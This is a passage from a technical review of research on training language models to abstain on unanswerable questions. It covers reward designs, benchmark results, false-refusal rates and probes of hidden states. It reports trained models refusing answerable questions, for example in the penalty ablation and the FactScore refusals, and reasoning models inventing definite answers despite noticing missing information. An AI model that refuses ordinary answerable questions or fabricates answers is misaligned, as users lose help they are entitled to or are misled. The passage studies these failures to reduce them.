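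The table covers the version in which the model summarised its reasoning for the judge that scored long answers. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers, and is presumably mostly refusals.

| Model | SelfAware refused | SUM refused | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 71% → 86% | 41% → 84% | 37% → 46% | 62% → 28% | 2% → 26% |
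| Qwen3-4B | 54% → 97% | 6% → 74% | 34% → 45% | 66% → 29% | 0% → 26% |

After training, both models refused about a quarter of the trivia questions but answered more of them correctly than before. The refusals must therefore have mainly replaced wrong answers, although the models could also have refused some questions they knew the answer to, with newly learned answers making up the difference. Together with the rise on SelfAware, this is a much better result than refusing everything outside maths.

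But it isn't a clean test of transfer, because the reward covered both trivia the models got wrong and maths that nobody could solve, and either could have produced the gain on SelfAware. The controls are also similar to the trivia used in training, and a model can distinguish trivia from SelfAware's speculative questions by style alone.

Caution came quickly. The share of wrong answers that MiMo-7B gave on TriviaQA dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mostly afterwards. Part of the reason may be the way the algorithm compares responses. Wang and colleagues used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and scores each one relative to the others:

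advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong and the other is an abstention that earns a reward of 0.1. The abstention's advantage is about 2.65, and would be the same if abstaining earned 1. So on questions a model never gets right, even a tiny reward for abstaining strongly reinforces abstention. If one of the other seven responses is correct, the mean reward rises to about 0.14, which is more than the abstention earns, so training discourages abstaining.

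The trained models also refused some requests for biographies in FactScore, a test of long factual answers. Human evaluators found that Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of them and MiMo-7B about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the short-answer training, but the long-answer reward may have contributed. It gave a response full marks for accuracy if the judge could verify every claim, so a refusal could have received full marks because it contains no claims.

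### Abstain-R1

Abstain-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is first fine-tuned with supervision on about 4,600 examples from parts of AbstentionBench, including FalseQA, KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and UMWP. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. Liang and colleagues tested the model on Abstain-Test, which draws on the same parts of AbstentionBench plus SUM's test set. The model had trained on all the main kinds of question in the test, so its overall score isn't evidence of transfer.

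The results by domain are still useful because they report refusals, false refusals and explanations separately. The arrows compare the original model with Abstain-R1. The last column gives the share of all unanswerable questions that Abstain-R1 refused with a correct explanation, as judged by o4-mini.

| Domain | Unanswerable: refused | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
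|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0% | 62% |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% | 80% |
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% | 97% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% → 76% | 24% → 29% | 60% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% | 35% |
| World knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% | 44% |
| Medical | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% | 47% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% | 19% |

Abstain-R1 did best in maths, where it refused far more unanswerable problems, usually explained the flaw in them, and stopped refusing solvable ones. In fact-checking, it refused 73% of unanswerable questions, such as whether bananas or oranges come from an apple tree, but it also refused half of the answerable ones. Fewer than half of its correct refusals there included a correct explanation. In world knowledge, its refusal rate on answerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 37%.

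#### What maths alone taught

The ablations by Liang and colleagues, which left out part of the training, are more revealing. One variant skipped the supervised stage and used only reinforcement learning on SUM. It provides the closest thing here to a controlled test of whether training on one kind of unanswerable question carries over to others.

| Training | Unanswerable: refused | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
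|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on SUM only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 37.0% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 20.4% | 55.1% |

Some of the improvement in the second row must come from the maths questions. The paper doesn't report this variant's results by domain, but its other figures imply that about a third of the questions are maths. Even if the variant refused every unanswerable maths question, it must have refused about 48% of the other unanswerable questions, compared with 11% for the original model. By the same reasoning, it refused at most about 19% of answerable questions outside maths, down from 26%.

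Refusals of unanswerable questions in other subjects rose at least fourfold, while refusals of answerable ones fell. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the 99% on SelfAware.

It's less clear which kinds of question benefited. Many questions in the test are missing information, such as a clinical detail in a medical case, which makes them similar to what SUM teaches. Results on questions with false premises and on unsolved problems may have improved much less than the average.

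The last column is another reason for caution, because this variant correctly explained only about one in eight of its refusals. It had no supervised examples of explanations, so it may have detected flaws that it couldn't describe. But the figures would be the same if it had detected only that something was wrong, which wouldn't be enough to correct a false premise or ask for a missing dose.

Removing unanswerable questions from the training had the opposite effect. The resulting model refused 4.4% of unanswerable questions and 0.5% of answerable ones, both lower rates than the original model's. It answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1. So a lower willingness to refuse also carries over from maths to other subjects.

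#### The cost of a false refusal

Liang and colleagues also varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

| Penalty | Unanswerable: refused | Answerable: refused | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| −0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| −1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Without a penalty, the model scores best on unanswerable questions but refuses over a third of the answerable ones. Shi and colleagues' reward also lacks this penalty. Their models differ from this one in other ways, but they may well also refuse many ordinary factual questions.

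#### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

Two other tests used datasets that Abstain-R1 had not trained on. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, the refusal rate rose from 82.3% for the original model to 91.4% for Abstain-R1. The original model's high rate suggests that SelfAware is an easy test for a model whose prompt allows it to say "I don't know".

Abstain-QA consists of multiple-choice questions and has answerable controls. Its three parts gave quite different results:

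- PopQA, on facts about well-known and obscure subjects: refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 35.8% to 60.6%, and refusals of answerable ones from 8.6% to 12.0%.
- Questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India: refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 39.7% to 45.5%, and of answerable ones from 35.4% to 38.9%.
- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam: refusals of unanswerable questions hardly changed (15.0% to 14.6%), and refusals of answerable ones fell from 4.6% to 2.6%.

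The PopQA result suggests that the improvement can carry over to new datasets, but it doesn't extend to every subject. These results also can't show that the maths training caused the improvement, because the supervised stage covered many kinds of question.

### Asking for what is missing

For the owner of the dog on prednisone, "I don't know" is a poor reply. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a reward around this difference. Their method, ACA-RL, sorts responses to incomplete problems into five types:

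| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the missing information | −1.0 |

The training data consist of ordinary maths problems and versions with a necessary condition removed or made vague. A program maps the steps of each solution, alters a condition that the answer depends on, and rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally. The model is tested on the same kind of problem, using 274 new ones checked by people and the UMWP and SUM test sets. The experiment therefore doesn't test transfer to false premises, unsolved problems or future events.

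Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with "IDK-RL", which, like Shi and colleagues' method, rewards only correct answers and "I don't know". Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 for helpful behaviour on the new problems with ACA-RL and 48.7 with IDK-RL. The difference was larger for Qwen3-14B (57.2 and 49.4). These scores use the same five types as ACA-RL's reward, so models trained with ACA-RL have a built-in advantage.

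On a separate measure of plain abstention, Qwen3-8B scored lower with ACA-RL than with IDK-RL (91% versus 95% on UMWP, and 85% versus 91% on SUM), possibly because it sometimes asked a question instead of giving up. But the model trained only on solvable problems scored 74% for abstention on UMWP and 9 for helpful behaviour. The two measures are hard to reconcile, so the abstention figures deserve little weight.

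Tong and colleagues used accuracy to check for false refusals. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ACA-RL lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 93.9% to 91.5% and left its average on LiveBench, a broader test, unchanged at 59.0%. False refusals can't have been common there, unless other improvements hid them. IDK-RL scored lower on GSM8K, at 88.0%.

Training on one kind of unanswerable maths problem can fail to carry over to other kinds. In a comparison limited to maths, Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equal amounts of data from three sources and tested it on the same 274 problems. The model scored 51.7 for helpful behaviour after training on their own data, 47.4 after training on SUM, and 15.4 after training on Treecut-style data, made by removing a link from a problem's chain of reasoning.

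As in Wang and colleagues' work, plain abstention appeared early in training, while clarifying questions and conditional answers increased more gradually. Those two responses suit fewer kinds of unanswerable question than "I don't know" does. Asking for a missing detail is the right response to the question about the dog's dose, but asking the user for more information about an unsolved problem in physics would wrongly imply that the user could settle it.

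### Stopping when something is missing

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that models that write out long chains of reasoning typically mentioned the missing information in an unanswerable question within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on, often to a definite answer. This suggests that these models need to act on the flaws they already detect more than they need to learn to detect them.

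The team's reward, called SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If a model first mentions it in sentence 5, writes 20 sentences and correctly abstains, the penalty is 0.375 and the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after 10 sentences, the reward is 0.75. When no sentence mentions missing information, the penalty is zero.

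Training and testing used different questions from the same two benchmarks, AbstentionBench and QuestBench. QuestBench removes one quantity from school maths problems. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also penalised length. The table gives average results on AbstentionBench for the models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | Subjective or false premise: abstained | Other unanswerable: abstained | Subjective or false premise, answerable controls: correct | Other answerable: correct |
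|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Accuracy and length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

SURE produced smaller gains in abstention but no loss of accuracy. Rewarding accuracy alone produced more abstention but lowered scores by 8 points on the controls for subjective and false-premise questions. Those two categories make up 17% of the AbstentionBench test, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

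The 15-point gain on subjective and false-premise questions may come from training on those categories rather than from transfer. Most of the training concerned missing information, but it also included subjective and false-premise examples from AbstentionBench.

Accuracy on answerable questions is an indirect check for false refusals, since wrong answers lower it too. Tsvilodub and colleagues report the false refusal rate directly for one model. After training with SURE, Qwen3-4B abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions in a held-out sample. The rate was 33.3% for a method that stopped the original model's reasoning when a probe predicted that the question was unanswerable. Without a figure for the original model alone, it isn't clear whether SURE raised or lowered the rate.

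### Questions about dates

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about time, but they concern the past, so it doesn't fill the gap for future events. It uses TimeQA, where each question comes with a text. A question counts as unanswerable if the text is contradictory or ambiguous, so that no correct answer exists. In one example, GPT-4o was asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. It named Pierre Fabre, when it should have replied that there was no answer.

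To abstain here, a model has to compare the dates in the question with those in the text. This is more like the reading comprehension tasks in SQuAD 2.0 than a question about the governor of Texas in 2033, where the model would have to recognise that 2033 is in the future.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small models on worked reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. An answer to an answerable question earned up to 2 points, with one for an exact match and up to one for overlap in wording. Refusing an answerable question or inventing an answer to an unanswerable one earned nothing.

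This rule favours answering more than the rule from Shi and colleagues does. Suppose a question has an even chance of being unanswerable. Abstaining is then never worse than answering under Shi's rule, but under this one answering is better whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right if an answer exists. Partial credit for wording lowers that threshold further.

Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised correct abstentions on TimeQA's unanswerable questions by 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. That figure doesn't account for false refusals. It also isn't evidence of transfer to other kinds of unanswerable question, because the model was trained and tested on the same task. They also found that supervised fine-tuning made models overconfident, and that reinforcement learning carried a similar risk even though it improved their answers. The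 reward for a perfect answer was twice the reward for a correct abstention, which could well contribute to this risk.

### Abstaining because the prompt suggests it

In several of these experiments, the prompt itself suggested that a question might be unanswerable, a weakness that answerable controls would not reveal. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Liang and colleagues used a similar instruction for all the models they tested. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned the models, in both training and testing, that the task might lack information. Their alternative prompt, used to test whether models could still reason at length, also told the models to ask for clarification of underspecified questions.

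A model could learn to look for flaws only when instructed to. If the test includes the same instruction as training, the model will abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question and appear to have learned a general skill. It may even answer the controls correctly, because the instruction only prompts it to check for flaws. Without the instruction, it might answer every unanswerable question and score zero.

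There is good evidence that prompts can have effects this large. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples from the maths training data before each question, and only one of the five was unanswerable. With this prompt and no training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 59.2% of Abstain-Test's unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and 23.2% of the answerable ones, up from 18.8%. A single example of an unsolvable maths problem therefore produced most of the effect of reinforcement learning on thousands of them.

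This suggests that the original model could already recognise many flawed questions but needed a cue to respond to them. Training might make the response automatic, or it might tie the response more tightly to the cue. Researchers need to test the trained model with and without the instruction, on both unanswerable questions and controls, to find out which. The test without the instruction matters more in practice, because someone asking about a dog's medicine is unlikely to add that the question may be missing information.

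## Released models tested kind by kind

Tests of released models can show whether a model that abstains well on one kind of unanswerable question also abstains well on others, but not what caused the pattern, because the testers didn't control the training. In the results so far, how well models abstain varies widely between kinds, and a change that improves abstention on one kind often helps much less on another.

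### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on AbstentionBench. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models. The table leaves out eight models, discussed below, that represent different stages of training.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
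| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 77% |
| o1 | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 69% |
| OLMo 7B | 54% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, abstained only two percentage points more often. That gap is too small to mean much, because the automated judge (itself Llama 3.1 8B) was imperfect. On a sample labelled by people, it detected 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it marked as abstentions were correctly marked. The judge's prompt also stated whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that this label could be wrong. Including the label may have biased borderline judgments in the model's favour.

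False refusals seem to have been uncommon. On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions fell on questions where they should have abstained.

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B had these results:

| Scenario | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|
| Stale | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | 82% |
| Answer unknown | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Underspecified context | 69% |
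| False premise | 53% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that only questions with unknown answers were fairly easy for the leading models. The models did almost perfectly on Known Unknowns, a set of such questions that includes future events and unsolved problems, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all the patient's details removed. Their success on unknown answers may partly reflect surface cues, since this category also includes questions from KUQ, which a word-count classifier can largely sort.

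But results also vary a lot within a single scenario. On the three sets of problems with their context deleted, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the school maths problems, 70% of the harder maths problems and 53% of the graduate science questions. The school maths problems are open-ended, while the other two sets are multiple choice, and a list of options probably encourages a model to pick one. A low score for a scenario may therefore reflect the format or difficulty of its questions as well as the kind of flaw they contain.

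Different models led on different datasets, which suggests that abstention isn't one general skill. For example, o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general. The relationship between accuracy and abstention also varied. More accurate models abstained more on school maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

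### What each stage of training changed

Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, with a version released after each stage of training. The stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check.

| Stage | Abstained when it should, 8B | Abstained when it should, 70B |
|---|---|---|
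| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Preference optimisation | 53% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

The 8B model's overall result was flat after fine-tuning, but its abstention rose in most scenarios and dropped sharply for underspecified context.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few prompts with missing context. It did include CoCoNot's training set, and CoCoNot's test questions, which cover false premises, subjective questions and unknown answers, are part of AbstentionBench. Abstention therefore seems to have improved mainly on the kinds of question the model had seen in training, without carrying over to missing context. This is only suggestive, because the rest of the fine-tuning data could have taught the model to answer even when context was missing.

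The last stage lowered abstention by only one or two points. In the controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on solvable maths also reduced refusals, but by much more.

### Reasoning training

Training models to write out long chains of reasoning came with a much bigger loss. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average loss was 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as 24%. Relative to the original models' abstention rates, the losses were 30% and 39%.

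Both reasoning models answered more questions correctly than the models they came from, but their abstention got worse even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. This evidence comes from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, but it has no published counterpart without reasoning training, so nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison.

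Increasing s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the ladder's length was not given. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly identified the missing length and tried various values, but it still gave a definite answer of 6√2 metres per second. Kirichenko and colleagues found that final answers often left out uncertainty expressed in the reasoning. The models apparently had little trouble detecting the flaw in these questions, which agrees with what Tsvilodub and colleagues observed before they designed their reward for stopping early.

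### Models released in 2026

Newer models still differ greatly in how readily they abstain, but narrower tests suggest that this readiness often depends little on whether a question has an answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question had one version that included the correct answer and another that replaced it with an additional wrong answer. Both versions offered the option to abstain.

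When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36–49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). The models therefore differed mostly in how often they abstained whether or not the correct answer was present.

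Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, because each question is about a specific finding from one paper, and a model that doesn't know the finding has reason to abstain on both versions of the question. The test also covers only one kind of flaw, which is close to a false premise because the question implies that one of the options is right.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) covers more kinds, testing agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in eight categories of situation where they should hold back. GPT-5.4 scored between 19% and 70% depending on the category, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 33% and 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 45 points ahead in one category and 20 points behind in another, so a single level of caution can't describe either model.

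Tests that use bare questions may also overstate how often models correctly abstain. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models answer questions with the help of retrieved documents, and each question normally follows a short scenario about a player. Removing the scenario raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% on average across ten models, with almost no change in how often they attempted answerable questions. AbstentionBench uses mostly bare questions, so the models it tests might abstain less in real conversations.

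### Looking at a question from several angles

Methods that don't change a model's weights let researchers compare kinds of unanswerable question more cleanly, because they can run the same model on the same questions with and without the method. The simplest such method is a prompt. One by Kirichenko and colleagues described situations in which a model should not answer, and it raised abstention without many more false refusals. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that control robots, a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from 12% to 82%. Most categories ended up between 50% and 97%, so the prompt worked much better for some categories than for others.

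A more elaborate method is aspect-based causal abstention, from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*. It is meant for cases where a familiar answer drowns out other things the model knows. Asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all named Quasimodo, a character in a novel. When the researchers asked them to consider written records, they gave other answers. The method works as follows:

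1. Two copies of the model debate which perspectives, or aspects, matter for the question, and give each a weight. There are usually no more than five.
2. For each aspect, the model writes two chains of reasoning and samples four answers. A formula from causal inference uses the probabilities of those answers to score how far to trust the aspect.
3. A program converts the best answer from each aspect into a vector and measures how much the vectors disagree.

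The measure of disagreement is

D = Σ αᵢθᵢ / Σ αᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between aspect i's answer and the weighted average of all the answers, and αᵢ is the aspect's weight multiplied by its trust score. If D is above 0.5, the model abstains because its knowledge conflicts. If the average answer is close in meaning to "I don't know", it abstains because it lacks knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers. The whole procedure takes about 25 calls to the model per question.

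Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-NeMo 12B, and sorted the unanswerable questions by AbstentionBench's scenarios.

| Scenario | Questions | Gain in correct abstentions, smallest to largest of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 160 | 6–9 points |
| False premise | 71 | 7–18 points |
| Subjective | 100 | 5–12 points |
| Underspecified context | 156 | 7–26 points |
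| Underspecified intent | 86 | 6–7 points |

Performance improved on every kind of question, but by different amounts. Underspecified context had the largest gain in percentage points, partly because it had the most room to improve. Mistral-NeMo, for example, went from 17% to 43%. But the method removed the largest share of failures on questions with false premises. For Mistral-NeMo, it removed about half of those failures, compared with 31% for underspecified context and around 20% for unknown answers and unclear intent. For GPT-4.1, it removed 45% of the failures on false premises and 10% of those on underspecified context.

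These differences are uncertain. GPT-4.1's gain on false premises amounts to five questions. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4.1 on all of KUQ's unanswerable questions, implying success rates from 80% to 94%. The "underspecified context" items seem to be unanswerable claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that isn't part of AbstentionBench, because the number of items exactly matches the number of those claims. Claims in that group have too little evidence or conflicting evidence, whereas an underspecified question leaves out a detail needed to answer it, such as a dog's weight.

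On KUQ, the method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on answerable questions from 71.8% to 74.8%, so it did not simply make the model refuse more there. But the results depend heavily on the thresholds. In a separate test on 200 questions, strict thresholds produced 88% correct abstention and 40% accuracy on answerable questions, while loose ones produced 28% and 57%. Nguyen and colleagues did not report answerable controls for each scenario, so some of the unevenness across kinds of question could arise because one threshold suits some kinds better than others.

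The method fails when every aspect leads to the same false answer. In an audit of GPT-4.1's errors, this failure accounted for 70 of the 100 missed abstentions on KUQ. Filtering by semantic entropy has the same weakness.

### Answering a different question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) argue that all these failures have one explanation, which is that a model that should have abstained has usually answered a different question from the one the user asked. If the question lacks a detail, the model supplies one. If the user's intention is unclear, it picks an interpretation. If the premise is false, it treats the premise as true or changes it. If the question is subjective, it answers a question about general opinion instead. If nobody knows the answer, it adds invented content that makes the question answerable.

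If this is right, one test could catch every kind of flaw. Their method, trace inversion, has the model reason about a question and then reconstruct the question from the reasoning alone. If the reconstructed question differs from the original, the system abstains.

For example, one AbstentionBench problem reads only "How many bolts in total does it take?" after its context is deleted. In its reasoning, s1.1 treated the question as one about the Golden Gate Bridge, and it answered 1,000,000. A question reconstructed from that reasoning would probably mention the bridge, so it would obviously not match the original.

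Trace inversion beat the best of five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The score was the share of decisions in which the system kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. But only three of the nine datasets contain unanswerable questions: UMWP (maths problems), Quail (questions about a passage) and BBQ (questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype). In all three, the questions are usually unanswerable because information is missing. The experiments therefore don't test the account on false premises, unsolved problems or future events.

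Even among those three datasets, no single method of comparing the two questions worked best on all of them. Gourabathina and colleagues used three methods and took a majority vote. The table gives averages over four models, calculated from the paper's results for each.

| Way of comparing the questions | UMWP | Quail | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 84% | 61% | 62% |
| Asking the model whether they match | 72% | 71% | 62% |
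| A separate model that checks for unsupported content | 56% | 59% | 79% |
| Majority vote | 78% | 67% | 65% |

A different single comparison did best on each dataset, and each time it beat the vote. Sentence vectors work well when the model has invented a number, because that changes the text a lot. They do badly on BBQ, where the change can be tiny. For example, one question asked whether a grandson or his grandfather was not comfortable using a phone, and the reconstruction asked who was "more likely" not to be comfortable. So even if all these failures are misreadings, detecting them seems to take several different skills.

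The account fits false premises and future events poorly. AbstentionBench asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and OLMo 7B replied that he began it in 1938. A question reconstructed from that reply would match the user's, so trace inversion would find no mismatch. It would also find none if a model named a host country for the 2050 Olympics. The account isn't helped by saying that the model answered a question about a world in which Orwell wrote the book, because almost any wrong answer fits that description and comparing the two questions can't reveal it.

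The ladder problem raises a different difficulty for trace inversion. The model repeatedly noted that the length was missing but answered anyway, so it hadn't misread the question. Its reasoning also quoted the question word for word, so a question reconstructed from that reasoning might just be a copy. But trace inversion also did well on datasets where every question has an answer, which suggests that a mismatch between the original and reconstructed questions is a useful sign of error in general. Running it on FalseQA, with the matching true-premise questions as controls, would show whether it can detect false premises too.

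## Evidence from the models' internal states

If a model represented questions it would get wrong and questions nobody could answer in the same way, training it to decline one kind should also make it decline the other. Researchers can use probes to look for a shared signal without training the model. The results suggest that hidden states mostly distinguish the two kinds, that representations of different sorts of missing information overlap considerably, and that false premises produce only a weak signal. But surface cues confound much of this evidence, and probes can't show which signals abstention training would act on.

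### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner tested five small models on up to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them unanswerable. Each model answered every question once, which gave three groups: answerable questions it got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

Wagner recorded the model's output confidence and its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, both from the same pass through the model. Output confidence combines the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with a measure of the model's uncertainty about the first token. Wagner trained the same kind of simple classifier on each, once to predict whether the answer was correct and once to predict whether the question had an answer. The table gives each classifier's AUROC.

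| Classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, predicting correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, predicting answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, predicting correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, predicting answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

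Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but poorly whether the question was answerable. Hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly in every model, and in the three larger models they also predicted correctness well.

The group averages for Gemma show how the two signals differ. The scores are standardised, so a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

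| Group | Output confidence | Answerability score from hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The groups occupy three of the four corners of a chart with confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical axis, a pattern Wagner calls an L shape. Confidence separates correct answers from the rest, and unanswerable questions stand apart on the answerability score. The other four models show much the same pattern.

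The second column could be an artefact of the labels. The classifier's training examples put right and wrong answers in the same class, so it wasn't trained to tell them apart. Wagner therefore trained another classifier on only the correctly answered and the unanswerable questions, and checked where the wrongly answered ones fell. They fell near the correct ones, between 71% and 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the correct average. The new score separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98.

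This rules out the labels as the cause, but not the wording. The questions a model got wrong and the ones it got right are all trivia, so a classifier that only recognised trivia would give the same result. Wagner acknowledges that word counts alone separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions fairly well. The control therefore can't establish that a model represents unanswerability separately from its own ignorance.

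The wrong answers also lay slightly closer to the unanswerable side than the right ones did, and the shift grew with model size. They were 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the correct average in the smallest model and 71% in the largest. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 36 to 54 wrong answers per model and harder trivia may be worded a little more like speculation. But a partly shared signal in larger models would produce the same shift.

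### What low confidence would catch

The opposite control would be more useful for predicting the effects of training. R-Tuning uses only answerable questions, so the matching probe would be trained to separate right answers from wrong ones and then tested on unanswerable questions. Wagner doesn't report this test for hidden states.

Output confidence separates right from wrong answers without labels for which questions are answerable. Confidence on unanswerable questions is similar to confidence on wrong answers, and 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations lower than on correct ones. A model that learned to say "I don't know" whenever its confidence was low would therefore also decline to answer many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

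The AUROC of 0.54–0.67 for confidence does not contradict this. It compares unanswerable questions with all the answerable ones, most of which the models got wrong, so confidence was low on both kinds. A model that knew more trivia would answer more of the answerable questions confidently, and its confidence should separate the two kinds better.

How much low confidence would help depends on the kind of question. Wagner also asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. On CREPE's false-premise questions, confidence was close to chance in most models, with AUROCs of 0.49–0.58.

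Becker and colleagues' training helped with questions about invented animals and countries but not with false premises about familiar things. We would expect this if the training mostly taught the model to say "I don't know" when its confidence was low. The results fit that explanation but don't yet establish it, because the two experiments used different models and nobody measured what the training acted on in either one.

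Hidden states can also indicate that a model doesn't know an answer when its confidence does not. In another test, Wagner used items about capitals, official languages and currencies, varying only the country within each topic. Some countries, such as Nauru and the Comoros, were real but obscure enough that the model probably didn't know the answer. For capitals, features of Gemma's hidden states identified items about these countries with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for output measures. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.52. The samples were small, with 59 groups of items for capitals and 28 for languages and currencies.

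The questions about these obscure countries are ones the model doesn't know the answer to, although Wagner counts them under answerability. Training a classifier on them and testing it on SelfAware would show whether the two kinds of question share a signal, but Wagner doesn't report that test either.

If correctness and answerability are separate, a system that abstains should check both. Wagner tried a rule that answers only when two scores are high enough, one for confidence and one for answerability. The system had to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions it would get wrong. For Llama, the test contained only 16 correct answers. The rule kept 12 of them, a threshold on confidence alone kept 5, and a single score that combined the two signals kept 13. This suggests that the gain comes from using both signals rather than from keeping them separate.

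### False premises leave a weaker trace

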